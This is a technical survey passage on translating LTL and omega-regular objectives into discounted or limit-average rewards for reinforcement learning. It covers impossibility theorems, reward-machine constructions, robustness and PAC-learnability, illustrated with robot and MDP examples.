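All the guarantees for discounted reward require a γ that is high enough for the given environment, and such a γ below 1 exists. Alur and colleagues prove that γ can't always be chosen before the transition probabilities are known. For some sets of states and actions, whatever the discounted reward machine, there are transition probabilities under which a reward-optimal policy fails to maximise the probability of reaching the target states.

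Their environment has a start, a goal where b holds, a waiting room and a dead end. At the start, the robot picks one of two routes. The quick route leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to the dead end. The slow route leads to the waiting room, where at each step the robot stays with probability w and otherwise moves to the goal. The robot never leaves the goal or the dead end.

Suppose that a designer has already fixed γ and the rewards. Scaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't affect which policies are optimal. The proof then chooses the probabilities:

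1. Consider p = 1 and w = 1. The quick route is certain to reach the goal, while the slow route leaves the robot in the waiting room for ever. The quick run must therefore have a higher return than the run that waits for ever. Call the difference ε.
2. Choose a number of steps t so large that all rewards after step t add up to at most ε/2.
3. Lower w slightly below 1, so that the robot is still in the waiting room after t steps with probability very close to 1. The slow route now reaches the goal with certainty, but its expected return exceeds the return of waiting for ever by at most ε/2 plus a small amount, which a suitable w keeps below ε/8.
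4. Lower p slightly below 1, so that the expected return of the quick route falls by at most ε/4.
5. The quick route still has the higher expected return, by at least ε/8. But it reaches the goal with probability p, which is less than 1, and the slow route reaches it with probability 1.

The proof never uses the size of the reward machine. It therefore also applies to rewards that depend on the entire history, so extra memory doesn't help.

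For a numerical case, take γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on first reaching the goal. Let the quick route succeed immediately with probability 0.9, and let the robot on the slow route have a chance of 0.01 of arriving at each step. The quick route is worth 0.9. The slow route is worth

0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50,

so the agent prefers a 10 per cent risk of never arriving to a route that is certain to succeed.

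If the designer rewards the robot for time spent in the waiting room, a reward large enough to make it choose the slow route would also make it choose a waiting room with no exit. Over any fixed number of steps, a room that the robot leaves very rarely is almost indistinguishable from one it never leaves, and discounting makes later steps count for almost nothing. This is the same continuity of discounted return as before, applied to probabilities.

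The theorem extends to recurrence and persistence. Once the robot reaches the goal, b holds for ever, so in this environment "eventually b", "b infinitely often" and "from some point on, always b" have the same probability under every policy. A reward that preserved optimality for recurrence or persistence would also preserve it for reachability here, which the theorem rules out.

Alur and colleagues note that a small change to the proof covers safety. Suppose a robot can either take a single 10 per cent risk of breaking down and be safe from then on, or accept a risk of 0.0001 at every step for ever, which makes an eventual breakdown certain. With a reward of −1 for a breakdown and γ = 0.99, the first option is worth −0.1 and the second about −0.0099. The agent chooses the second because the breakdown is likely to come so late that discounting almost eliminates its penalty.

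Blackwell's theorem is consistent with all this, since it guarantees a threshold below 1 for each environment separately. Finitely many environments also have a common threshold below 1, the largest of their individual thresholds. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this fact, treating each reasoning problem as a finite-horizon environment. With infinitely many environments, the thresholds can approach 1. In the example with the 0.9 quick route, the threshold is about 0.9989 when the slow route's chance per step is 0.01, and about 0.99999 when it is 0.0001.

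### Changing the environment as well as the reward

An optimality-preserving translation leaves the environment unchanged, while the stopping construction adds a state to it. This raises the question of whether the theorem still holds when the translation may change the environment. Alur and colleagues study such changes, which they call "sampling-based reductions". In these reductions, the designer may build a new environment around the old one, as long as a simulator of the old environment is enough to simulate the new one and a fixed rule converts policies for the new environment into policies for the old one.

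They use a reduction of this kind to show that several discount factors are no more powerful than one. The reduction gives every state the highest of the original factors, and adds a chance of ending the run to each state whose factor was lower. With factors of 0.99 and 0.9999, an accepting state ends the run with probability 1 − 0.99/0.9999, or about 0.0099, and its reward rises slightly to compensate. Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme is therefore ordinary discounting in a modified environment, and its threshold for γ still depends on the transition probabilities.

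Alur and colleagues left open whether some other reduction, to either discounted or limit-average reward, could avoid that dependence. A short argument shows that no reduction to discounted reward can. Suppose a robot stands at a closed door with a charger behind it. At each step the robot can wait, and the door lets it through with probability q. It can also gamble on another way in, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks the robot permanently. If q is positive, an optimal policy never gambles, because waiting is certain to succeed eventually. If q is 0, an optimal policy is certain to gamble at some point.

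Suppose a reduction turns this into a finite environment with discounted reward. That environment has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and for every q at least one of them is optimal. One of these policies must therefore be optimal for infinitely many of the values q = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Discounted values change continuously with the transition probabilities, so this policy is also optimal at q = 0. The fixed rule would then have to convert it into a policy that both never gambles and is certain to gamble, which is impossible.

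The argument doesn't apply to limit-average reward, because the average can be discontinuous in q. If the robot earns 1 at every step once it is through the door, waiting has an average of 1 for every positive q but 0 when q is 0.

### What known bounds on the probabilities buy

A designer usually knows something about the environment. The theorem allows probabilities as extreme as its proof requires, but the designer may be able to rule out such extremes. For reachability, it's easy to see how much must be ruled out. Suppose the best policy takes m steps on average to arrive, counting only the runs that do. With a reward of 1 on arrival, discounting lowers that policy's value by at most m(1 − γ), and it never raises any other policy's value above its true success probability. The agent's chosen policy therefore has a success probability within m(1 − γ) of the best.

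If the designer can accept a shortfall of δ, a horizon of m/δ is enough. In the numerical example, the slow route has an average delay of m = 99 steps and the gap is δ = 0.1, so a horizon of 990 steps is enough. This is only about 11% more than the exact requirement of about 891 steps.

A lower bound ε on the nonzero transition probabilities limits m. In an environment with n states, some path leads to the goal in at most n − 1 steps from any state where success is still possible, and the agent follows that path with probability at least ε^(n−1). A horizon of (n−1)/(δε^(n−1)) is therefore enough. With probabilities of at least 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.01, this is 4 million steps for five states and 10¹³ for eleven.

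Many environments need far shorter horizons than this worst case, but some need exponentially long ones. The robot that had to win 20 coin tosses in a row took about 2.1 million tosses on average, although no probability in that environment was below one half. If it could instead take a quick route with a 0.9 chance of success, it would need a horizon of roughly 19 million steps to choose correctly.

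A lower bound on the probabilities still doesn't guarantee an exactly optimal policy. Two quick routes might have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.500001, with the better one slightly slower, and a floor of 0.1 on the transition probabilities allows even smaller gaps. To rule out arbitrarily small gaps, the designer needs to know something like a common denominator for the probabilities, as in the bounds on the Blackwell threshold. Allamigeon and colleagues stress that any such bound needs an assumption of this kind, and add that a common denominator arises naturally when someone estimates the probabilities from counts in past data. But the guarantee then holds for the estimated environment, whose probabilities may differ from the real ones.

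A long horizon also makes learning harder. Allamigeon and colleagues cite learning methods whose complexity grows with the cube of the horizon when the probabilities are unknown. For such a method, moving from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.9999 multiplies the horizon by 100 and the complexity by about a million.

Choosing the parameters is still not routine. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, argues that existing LTL methods with proofs of optimality are impractical because they need too many samples and because it is unclear how to set the parameters the proofs depend on.

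Another option, which Xuan and colleagues attribute to Bozkurt and colleagues, is to let both discount factors rise towards 1 during training. In any given environment, a rising γ eventually passes the threshold, so the designer doesn't have to know it in advance. But the learner can't tell when that has happened. A policy that has been stable for a long time may still change, because the γ at which a slow but certain route becomes better than a quick gamble can be arbitrarily close to 1.

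## Limit-average reward: enough for every omega-regular objective if the reward has memory

Limit-average reward does not depend on any finite beginning of a run, and neither do recurrence and persistence. Replacing the first million steps of a run does not change whether b holds infinitely often (recurrence) or from some point on (persistence).

Reachability and safety depend on the beginning of a run, but only on whether a certain event has occurred, which the two-state machine of Alur and colleagues records. The event in the table is the first b for reachability and the first step where b fails for safety.

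| Internal state | Reward per step for "eventually b" | Reward per step for "always b" |
|---|---|---|
| The event hasn't happened yet | 0 | 1 |
| The event has happened | 1 | 0 |

The expected average equals the probability of satisfying the objective, so a quick route that succeeds with probability 0.9 has an expected average of 0.9, and a route that is certain to succeed has an expected average of 1, however slow it is.

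As with total reward, the method extends to any logical combination of reachability and safety. The machine now gives a reward of 1 at every step where the run would satisfy the requirement if no further events occurred. This doesn't work for recurrence, which requires infinitely many b's, because only finitely many have occurred at any step.

### One machine for all environments

The two-state machines read only labels (whether b holds), so a designer can attach the same machine to any robot in any building. Alur and colleagues prove that no such machine exists for "b infinitely often". Their proof uses the quiet loop and the detour from the comparison of single runs, but it concerns optimal policies, so it rules out more than separation.

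Call a loop through the machine's internal states busy if b holds at every step of it, and quiet if b holds at none.

1. Suppose some machine preserves optimality in every environment, and scale its rewards to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take any busy loop and any quiet loop. In an environment where one action drives the machine round the busy loop for ever and another drives it round the quiet loop, the first action satisfies recurrence and the second violates it. The busy loop must therefore have the higher average reward. The machine has finitely many loops that repeat no state on the way, so there is a smallest difference ε between a busy and a quiet one.
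3. Take a quiet loop of k steps and a detour of d steps that starts from the same internal state, contains a b and returns. Going round the quiet loop m times for every detour gives a mixed loop. Its average exceeds that of the quiet loop by at most d/(mk + d), and a large enough m brings this below ε/2.
4. Now build an environment with two actions. One starts the mixed loop with certainty. The other starts a busy loop with probability p and otherwise leads to a state where b never holds.
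5. The busy loop's average is at least ε/2 above the mixed loop's, so for p close enough to 1 the gamble still has the higher expected average. But it satisfies recurrence only with probability p, while the mixed loop satisfies it with certainty.

The patrol robot is the simplest case. The steady route is a mixed loop with nine quiet steps per recharge, and the risky route is a gamble on a busy loop with p = 0.9.

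More memory lets the reward handle longer loops, but it can still fail. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step where the robot has recharged within the last ten steps. The steady route now averages 1 and the risky route 0.9, as they should. On a loop of 100 steps, however, the steady route would average only 0.1. If the environment were deterministic and known to have n states, a window of n steps would be enough, because a robot that can keep recharging can do so at least once every n steps. That window may not be enough in a random environment. If the charger works at random on one attempt in a thousand, the robot is still certain to recharge infinitely often, but with a ten-step window it gets the reward on only about 1 per cent of steps.

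The theorem covers a single reward machine that reads labels and is used in every environment. Alur and colleagues left open whether a translation could work if it built a different reward machine for each set of states and actions, without knowing the transition probabilities.

### The petrol station

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) answered this question. It first showed that a reward function without memory is not enough, even if it can read the states.

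Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At home the car can stay or drive to the station, and from the station it can only drive home. Nothing is random. A car that meets the objective stays at home for some number of steps, visits the station, returns and then stays at home for ever. Under an ordinary reward function, its limit-average reward equals the reward for one step of staying at home, which is also the average for a car that never leaves. So if visiting the station once is optimal, never visiting it is optimal too.

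No ordinary reward function gives optimality in this environment, even though the environment is known and every transition has probability 1. Discounting doesn't help, because an ordinary discounted reward always has a deterministic memoryless optimal policy, and this environment has only two such policies, "always stay" and "always drive". Neither meets the objective, since the first never refuels and the second refuels for ever.

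The three-state machine that counts visits solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 at each step while the count is one.

"Exactly once" may be an unfair test, because it depends on the beginning of the run and the average doesn't. An appendix to the paper therefore gives a second example, with a recurrence objective. In terms of the robot, the choice is between gambling and waiting. The gamble leads with probability p to a charger the robot can use at every step, and otherwise the robot never recharges. If it waits, then at each step it stays put with probability w, and otherwise recharges once and returns to the waiting place.

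- If p and w are both 1, the gamble always succeeds and the waiting robot never recharges. A step at the charger must therefore pay more than a step of waiting.
- If p and w are slightly below 1, the waiting robot is certain to recharge infinitely often, but nearly all its steps pay the lower waiting reward. The gamble has the higher average, although it can fail.

No ordinary reward function is right in both cases. In the environment with one b state and one other state, a reward of 1 per b was right for all transition probabilities, but this isn't true in larger environments.

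### Paying for commitment

The main theorem of Le and colleagues is that every omega-regular objective has an optimality-preserving translation to limit-average reward when the reward can have memory, which a finite reward machine provides. They first consider the case where the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

That designer can find the accepting end components of the product with a deterministic Rabin automaton. Giving a reward of 1 for every step spent inside one of them can reward behaviour that violates the objective. Suppose the patrol robot on the steady loop may also park. The loop together with the option of parking is an accepting end component, so a robot that parks there for ever would earn 1 at every step without recharging again.

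The solution is to pay for one particular way of behaving inside the component:

1. Find accepting end components that permit exactly one action in each state. Le and colleagues call these simple.
2. List enough of them to cover every state that belongs to any simple component. If a state belongs to several on the list, the first one counts. Each covered state then has one assigned action.
3. Give a reward of 1 at every step that starts in a covered state, and 0 at every other step.
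4. If the agent takes an unassigned action in a covered state, give no reward after that step, for ever.

Every accepting end component contains a simple one. If some state has two permitted actions, at least one of them starts a path that reaches an accepting state without passing through the first state again. We can keep that action, delete another and drop any states the agent can no longer reach, which leaves a smaller accepting end component. Repeating this step eventually leaves one action per state.

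Without rule 4, the translation would fail for persistence. Suppose that from some step on, the robot must recharge at every step, but it leaves the charger at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, returning at once each time. It violates persistence, yet it would lose so few rewards that its average would still be 1.

The machine needs at most one more internal state than the automaton, to record "has deviated", because it can read the environment's state directly. Le and colleagues also give a version of the construction that takes polynomial time.

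### Two inequalities

The proof compares a policy's expected average, avg(π), with its probability of satisfying the objective, prob(π), and shows two things weaker than equality.

First, avg(π) ≤ prob(π) for every policy π. Each run has an average of either 0 or 1. Once a run enters a covered state, its average is 0 if the agent ever deviates from the assigned actions and 1 if the agent follows them forever. In the second case, the run can move only to components earlier on the list, so it eventually stays in one of them. Each state there has only one assigned action, so with probability one the run visits every state of the component infinitely often and therefore satisfies the objective.

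Second, for every policy π there is a policy π′ with prob(π) ≤ avg(π′). The policy π′ copies π until the run reaches a covered state, then takes the assigned actions, which makes the average 1. Under π, almost every run that satisfies the objective ends up in an accepting end component and visits all of its states, including those of the simple component inside it. So π′ reaches a covered state with probability at least prob(π).

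Now let π be optimal for the reward and let σ be any other policy, with σ′ its modified copy. Then

prob(σ) ≤ avg(σ′) ≤ avg(π) ≤ prob(π),

so π is also optimal for the objective. If π is only within ε of the best average, the same chain puts it within ε of the best probability. This matters because a learner rarely finds an exactly optimal policy.

A policy's average reward doesn't always equal its probability of meeting the objective. A robot that parks for one step in each round of the loop still recharges infinitely often, but the machine gives it an average of 0. Only the best average and the best probability are guaranteed to be equal. That is still a stronger guarantee than an optimality-preserving translation has to provide, since such a translation need not preserve the best value.

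In the original patrol example, the steady loop and the state after surviving the hazard are both simple accepting components, and the broken-down state belongs to none. The robot earns 1 at every step on the steady route. On the risky route it does so with probability 0.9 and otherwise earns nothing, so the expected averages are 1 and 0.9. If the hazard disables the robot one time in a hundred, they become 1 and 0.99. The order stays correct without adjusting any penalty, because success earns the same reward on both routes.

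### Discovering the transitions

A designer who doesn't know which transitions are possible can't work out these components in advance, so Le and colleagues have the reward machine record transitions as they occur. Its internal state consists of the automaton's state, the set E of product transitions seen so far in the run, and a flag that is either up or down. At the start, E is empty and the flag is up.

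At each step, the machine works out the simple accepting components as if E contained every possible transition.

- If the flag is up and the current state belongs to one of these components, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- If the agent takes an unassigned action in such a component and the resulting transition is already in E, the flag goes down.
- If the transition is new, the machine adds it to E, raises the flag and revises its components.

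The flag replaces the permanent ban on rewards because a new transition can change the components, so an action that looked like a deviation may turn out to belong to a component the machine had not yet found.

On the steady patrol route, the robot earns nothing until it completes the loop, since an unfinished path isn't an end component. After that it earns 1 at every step. A robot that survives the hazard starts to earn 1 once it has recharged and returned to the same state. A broken-down robot also completes a loop, but this loop contains no recharge, so the robot earns nothing. The averages are again 1 and 0.9, because a delayed start doesn't affect them.

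The worn loop is a harder test. The robot is certain to break down there eventually, but the stopping construction overvalued the loop when breakdowns were rare. The new machine also gives rewards at first, because the loop looks safe until the first breakdown, which may take 10,000 recharges to occur. That breakdown adds a transition that leads out of the loop, so the loop is no longer an end component and the rewards stop. The average is 0 because only finitely many rewards were given.

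Both inequalities still hold, with small changes to the proof. There are only finitely many transitions to discover, so E stops growing in every run. If a run then has an average of 1, it stays in a component that is closed according to E. Almost surely, every action that the agent takes infinitely often produces all its possible outcomes, so the component is closed in the real environment too. This gives the first inequality.

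For the second, π′ copies π until it reaches a simple accepting component of the real environment and then takes that component's assigned actions. The policy π′ depends on unknown transitions, but the proof only requires that it exist. Because π′ starts taking the assigned actions as soon as it arrives, E contains no other actions for the states it visits from then on. No other component can therefore appear there and make the right action count as a deviation. The new transitions on arrival also raise the flag if it was down.

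### What the machine needs to see

The positive theorem doesn't contradict the negative one by Alur and colleagues, because Le and colleagues' machine reads states and actions as well as labels, and the designer builds it for a given set of states. Reading the states matters most. A machine that reads only labels can't distinguish a robot that is waiting a very long time for its next recharge from one that has broken down, since both produce long stretches without b. A machine that reads states can recognise the waiting place and check whether a way back to the charger has been recorded.

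Shao describes reward machines as less expressive than LTL because, like regular expressions, they can't specify anything about an infinite sequence. That is a fair description of the machine itself, which at any moment has read only a finite prefix, but the limit average is defined over the infinite sequence of rewards the machine produces.

The drawback is that the machine's number of internal states is exponential in the number of product transitions. For example, an environment with 4 states and 2 actions, combined with a two-state automaton, gives a product with 8 states. Each of its 16 state-action pairs can lead to 4 environment states, so there are 64 conceivable transitions and 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, possible records. A program can store and update only the current record, so it never has to write out the whole machine. But a learner that keeps a table of values has to treat each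 new record as a new situation, even if the robot is standing in the same place. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine shrinks to roughly the size of the automaton, even if the transition probabilities are unknown.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) and *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) address reachability, the problem that remains once the accepting components are known. The first describes its contributions as mainly theoretical, and the second cites Le and colleagues' translation.

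### Learning in one unbroken life

Algorithms that learn long-run averages usually have guarantees only for communicating environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Combining an environment with a reward machine often breaks this condition. Once the car has refuelled twice, for example, no action takes the machine's count back to one. Le and colleagues avoid needing the condition by solving a series of discounted problems with γ rising to 1.

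In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues restrict the objective and the environment instead. Under these restrictions, a standard average-reward algorithm can learn from a single run, without anyone returning the robot to its starting position.

The objectives they allow are called absolute liveness objectives. A sequence that satisfies one still satisfies it after any finite prefix is added. "Eventually b", "b infinitely often" and "from some point on, always b" all qualify. "Always b" and "b exactly once" don't, because a step added at the start can violate them. A designer can weaken any satisfiable objective into an absolute liveness objective by requiring only that some suffix of the run satisfy it. "Always b" then becomes persistence ("from some point on, always b"), and "b exactly once" becomes "b at least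 once, but finitely often".

The environment must be communicating, which is a strong restriction because it rules out permanent failures, such as the hazard that disables the patrol robot for good. If the agent can satisfy an absolute liveness objective at all, it can reach a suitable component from any state, so the best probability of satisfying it is always 0 or 1. The conflict between frequency and probability that the negative theorem depends on therefore never arises in its original form.

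A communicating environment can have a product with the automaton that isn't communicating. Suppose the objective is to settle on a for ever or on not-a for ever, and the automaton guesses which. After the guess, no path leads back to the other option, so a learner that can't restart could be stuck with an early mistake. Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton, but not the robot, to its initial state. The rewards are 1 for an accepting transition, a negative number c for a reset and 0 otherwise.

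If the penalty is large enough, a memoryless policy in the product has a negative average if it resets forever and an average of at least 0 if it eventually stops. An optimal policy therefore stops resetting at some point. If its average is positive, it keeps taking accepting transitions after the last reset, and the steps before that reset don't matter for an absolute liveness objective.

How large the penalty c must be depends on the environment. Suppose the robot must recharge infinitely often and, from some point on, always stay in radio contact. In a safe area it recharges every ten steps and never loses contact, which earns an average reward of 0.1 per step. In a second area it recharges at every step but briefly loses contact about once in 1,000 steps. By resetting after each loss, it can collect about 1,000 rewards per reset there, so c must exceed about 900 for the safe area to have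 the higher average. If contact fails once in 10,000 steps, c must exceed about 9,000. As with ζ and γ, the right value of c therefore depends on the environment, so the reward is not an optimality-preserving translation.

The theorem also covers only memoryless policies in the product. With a suitable choice of resets, an agent could stay on *a* for one step, reset, stay for two steps, reset, and so on, leaving *a* briefly each time. It would violate persistence but have the same average as an agent that stays on *a* forever. Le and colleagues' machine gives such a run an average of 0. The difference matters less in practice, because the learning algorithm that Kazemi and colleagues use searches for memoryless policies.

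That algorithm, differential Q-learning, keeps an estimate r̄ of the best achievable average alongside its table of action values. After each step it computes

error = reward − r̄ + (best value in the next state) − (value of the action taken),

and then moves both the action's value and r̄ a little in the direction of the error. Subtracting r̄ keeps the values finite without a discount factor.

### The experiments without resets to the start

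Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with the stopping construction and with the two discount factors, both combined with ordinary Q-learning. In the first experiment, no method could return the robot to its starting state. The researchers trained each method on each example with 200 random combinations of settings, for 10 million steps per combination. On many of the examples, the two older methods didn't find a satisfying policy under any combination. The new method found one on every example under at least some combinations.

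The second experiment allowed the older methods to restart regularly. The researchers tuned every method by hand, and a model checker confirmed that the resulting policies were optimal. Learning times in seconds for four of the ten models were as follows.

| Model | Product states | Average reward, no restarts | Stopping construction | Two discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
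| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was the fastest on three of the ten models and tied on a fourth. Its advantage is therefore that it works without restarts, since it doesn't generally learn faster when they are available. The choice of the penalty c also matters. A value of 1 was enough for eight models, but "doublegrid" used 2 and "adverse" used 150. Every environment was communicating, so none of the models tested a choice between a certain success and a probable one.

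### An average that finite memory can only approach

Kazemi and colleagues rank a temporal objective first and the average of an ordinary reward second. Optimizing the two in that order can require infinite memory, even in an environment with two states.

Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays in its workshop. Walking to the charger and walking back take one step each and earn nothing. The robot must visit the charger infinitely often. If it works for k steps between visits, each round takes k + 2 steps and its average is

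k/(k + 2).

With k = 198 this is 0.99. Every finite k gives less than 1. Any finite-memory policy that is certain to keep visiting the charger does so with some positive frequency, so its average is also below 1. But a robot that goes to the charger between stretches of work lasting 1 step, then 2, then 3 and so on visits it infinitely often and has an average of exactly 1. Its visits become ever rarer, which made recurrence hard to express but is useful to the designer here. This policy needs an unlimited counter.

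Theorists knew of this effect before anyone studied it in reinforcement learning. *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (2011) notes that combining a long-run average with a parity condition, another way to define omega-regular objectives, can require infinite memory even when there is no opponent. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský and Pérez, 2018) considers a learner in an environment that consists of a single end component. The learner must know which transitions are possible and a lower bound on their probabilities. With finite memory, it can satisfy the parity objective with probability one and, with any chosen confidence below 1, come within any chosen ε of the best average. With infinite memory, it can satisfy the objective on every run, with the same guarantee on the average.

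Kazemi and colleagues turn the combined problem into a single average-reward problem by adding one bit to the machine. While the bit is 0, the agent collects the ordinary reward, and at each step the bit changes to 1 with a small probability β. Every step then gives a reward lower than the worst ordinary reward, until the agent takes an accepting transition and the bit returns to 0. So the agent mostly collects ordinary reward, but from time to time it has to take an accepting transition to return to it. For small enough β and large enough reset penalties, the optimal memoryless policies in the product satisfy the objective with the highest possible probability and come within ε of the best average. Letting β shrink towards 0 as the agent runs removes the remaining gap but requires unlimited memory.

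In tests on seven problems with between 8 and 896 product states, every learned policy satisfied its objective with probability 1. On the two-state problem that requires infinite memory, the average reward was 0.999, and the limit was 1. On the other six, the best average was 0, and the measured averages were between −0.1 and 0.004.

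## What can be learned, and the case for discounting the objective itself

The reward machine of Le and colleagues makes the right policies optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. But a learner must estimate those probabilities from a finite number of samples, and the best policy for the estimates may do badly in the real environment. With limit-average reward, which can express every omega-regular objective, this can happen even when the errors in the estimates are small. Discounted reward tolerates small errors, but it can't express even reachability.

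### Robustness

Alur and colleagues call two environments δ-close if they have the same states, actions, initial state and labels, and each transition probability differs by at most δ. An objective is robust if, for every environment and every ε above 0, there is a δ above 0 such that any policy optimal in a δ-close environment is within ε of optimal in the original.

Discounted reward is robust. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved this in 2002, in a result known as the simulation lemma. For n states and rewards between 0 and 1, the argument can go as follows:

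1. Run the same policy in two δ-close environments, and let the random outcomes agree as often as the probabilities allow. At each step, the next states then differ with probability at most nδ/2.
2. The rewards at step i can differ only if the two runs have separated by then, which has probability at most (i+1)nδ/2.
3. Multiplying by γⁱ and summing over all steps gives a difference in value of at most nδ/(2(1−γ)²).

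A policy that is optimal for the estimates therefore loses at most twice this amount, or nδ/(1−γ)², in the real environment. With ten states and γ = 0.99, values can be as high as 100, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 through this bound requires estimates accurate to within 0.00001. This accuracy is hard to reach, but it doesn't depend on the environment's probabilities.

### From 1 to 1 − δ

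Safety objectives are not robust to small changes in the environment. Suppose a robot must never break down. It can wait in a doorway, or it can run across a hazard to a shelter where it would be safe forever. In the original environment, waiting is always safe and running is always fatal. In the changed environment, each of these outcomes has probability 1 − δ instead of 1.

| Environment | Probability of staying safe if the robot always waits | If it runs at once |
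|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 |
| Changed | 0 | δ |

In the changed environment, each step of waiting carries a risk δ of breaking down, so a robot that waits forever is certain to break down. Running gives it a chance δ of avoiding this. Running is therefore the best action however small δ is, so an error of one in a million in the estimates can be enough to make the robot choose it. In the original environment, running is the worst policy, scoring 0 instead of 1.

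The example follows a proof by Alur and colleagues, who point out that the proof also covers limit-average reward. In the two-state machine for safety, the expected average reward equals the probability of staying safe, so the numbers in the table are also average rewards.

With a discounted penalty of −1 for a breakdown, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.000001, waiting is worth about −0.0001 in the changed environment and running is worth about −1. The robot therefore waits in both environments. Waiting is the wrong choice for safety in the changed environment, but the robot gives up only a one-in-a-million chance of staying safe.

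### Why a reduction can't remove the problem

The closed-door argument ruled out an exact reduction from reachability to discounted reward in a modified environment. A designer might want such a reduction for safety, to gain robustness. Alur and colleagues prove a result about reductions from safety that applies to every robust target, including discounted reward.

Their theorem concerns robust reductions, in which a nearly optimal policy for the new problem always converts into a nearly optimal policy for the old one. The reduction must also be step-wise, meaning that each step of the new environment uses at most one step of the old. The proof uses the doorway:

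1. The original and changed environments have the same states, actions and labels, so the designer, who doesn't know the probabilities, must apply the same construction to both.
2. Because the construction is step-wise, the two new environments are also δ-close.
3. If the reduction is robust, there is some ε′ such that every policy within ε′ of optimal in the new version of the original environment converts into one that stays safe with probability at least 1/2.
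4. If the target is robust, then for small enough δ an optimal policy for the new version of the changed environment is within ε′ of optimal in the new version of the original. It therefore converts into a policy that stays safe in the original with probability at least 1/2.
5. But the converted policy must also be optimal in the changed environment, so it runs at once. In the original environment it stays safe with probability 0, which is a contradiction.

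The translation by Le and colleagues keeps nearly optimal policies nearly optimal. This result doesn't contradict this theorem, because the translation's target, limit-average reward, is not robust.

The proof still holds if each step of the new environment can use several steps of the old one, up to any fixed limit. In 2021 Alur and colleagues left open whether a reduction with no such limit could work, but noted that it might be impractical to simulate because a single step of the new environment could take arbitrarily long.

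### No bound on the number of samples

An algorithm is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if it finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that can be bounded in advance. The bound may depend on the number of states and actions, the size of the objective, the accuracy ε and the allowed probability of failure, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. Efficient PAC algorithms exist for discounted reward.

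Alur and colleagues prove that no PAC (probably approximately correct) learning algorithm exists for safety objectives. By their definition, such an algorithm outputs a policy after every step, and with the required probability, at most N of these policies are worse than ε-optimal.

For the proof, suppose a robot starts in one room and can move to a second room, from which it can't return. In environment A, the first room is safe and every step in the second carries a breakdown risk of δ. In environment B, the risks are swapped. The best policy in A is to stay in the first room, and the best policy in B is to move at once. Each scores 1. Take ε below 1/2. A policy within ε of the best in A must stay in the first room forever with probability at least 1 − ε, so in B it breaks down with at least that probability. Therefore no policy is within ε of the best in both environments.

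If at most N of the learner's first 2N + 1 policies are bad in A, then at least N + 1 are good in A, and all of these are bad in B. So the same series of policies can't meet the guarantee in both environments. But if δ is small enough, the learner will probably see no breakdown in 2N + 1 steps, and then A and B look identical. Suppose the guarantee can fail with probability 0.1 and the chance of seeing no breakdown is at least 0.9. Then the learner would have at least a 0.8 chance of seeing no breakdown and meeting the guarantee in A, and likewise for B. These two events are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. For N = 1,000, a risk of one in 20,000 per step is small enough to produce this contradiction.

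Since limit-average reward can express safety exactly, it has no PAC algorithm either.

### Which formulas escape

This theorem shows that some safety objective is unlearnable in the PAC sense, but it leaves open which other objectives are unlearnable. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, by Yang, Littman and Carbin, shows that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "Recharge within the first 20 steps" is finitary, but "eventually", "always", "infinitely often" and "from some point on, always" are not.

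The proof starts with the objective "eventually h" and two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads from g to h with probability p, action 2 leads from g to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

- Until the learner has seen an exit from g, it can't tell the environments apart.
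- Any policy's probabilities of reaching h in the two environments add up to 1, because the action that leads to h in one leads to the dead end in the other. The best policy reaches h with certainty in each, so for ε below 1/2 no policy is good in both.
- If the learner has seen no exit, it therefore picks a bad policy with probability at least 1/2 in one of the environments.
- The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1−p)ᴺ.

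For the failure probability to stay below η, half of (1−p)ᴺ must be at most η, which gives

N ≥ log(2η) / log(1−p).

With η = 0.1, the minimum number of samples is as follows.

| p | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

The minimum grows in proportion to 1/p, so no fixed number is enough for every environment. The bound applies even to a learner that can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

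To extend the result to all other non-finitary formulas, Yang, Littman and Carbin relabel the same environments. For "b infinitely often", b holds in g, always holds after the first exit, and never holds after the second. The agent is certain to leave g eventually, so a run satisfies the formula exactly when it takes the first exit, and the task is again "eventually h". The general proof uses the formula's Rabin automaton. If a formula is not finitary, its automaton has an accepting cycle from which it can reach a rejecting cycle, or the reverse. The labels repeat the starting cycle while the agent stays in g, then continue it forever after one exit or switch to the other cycle after the other exit.

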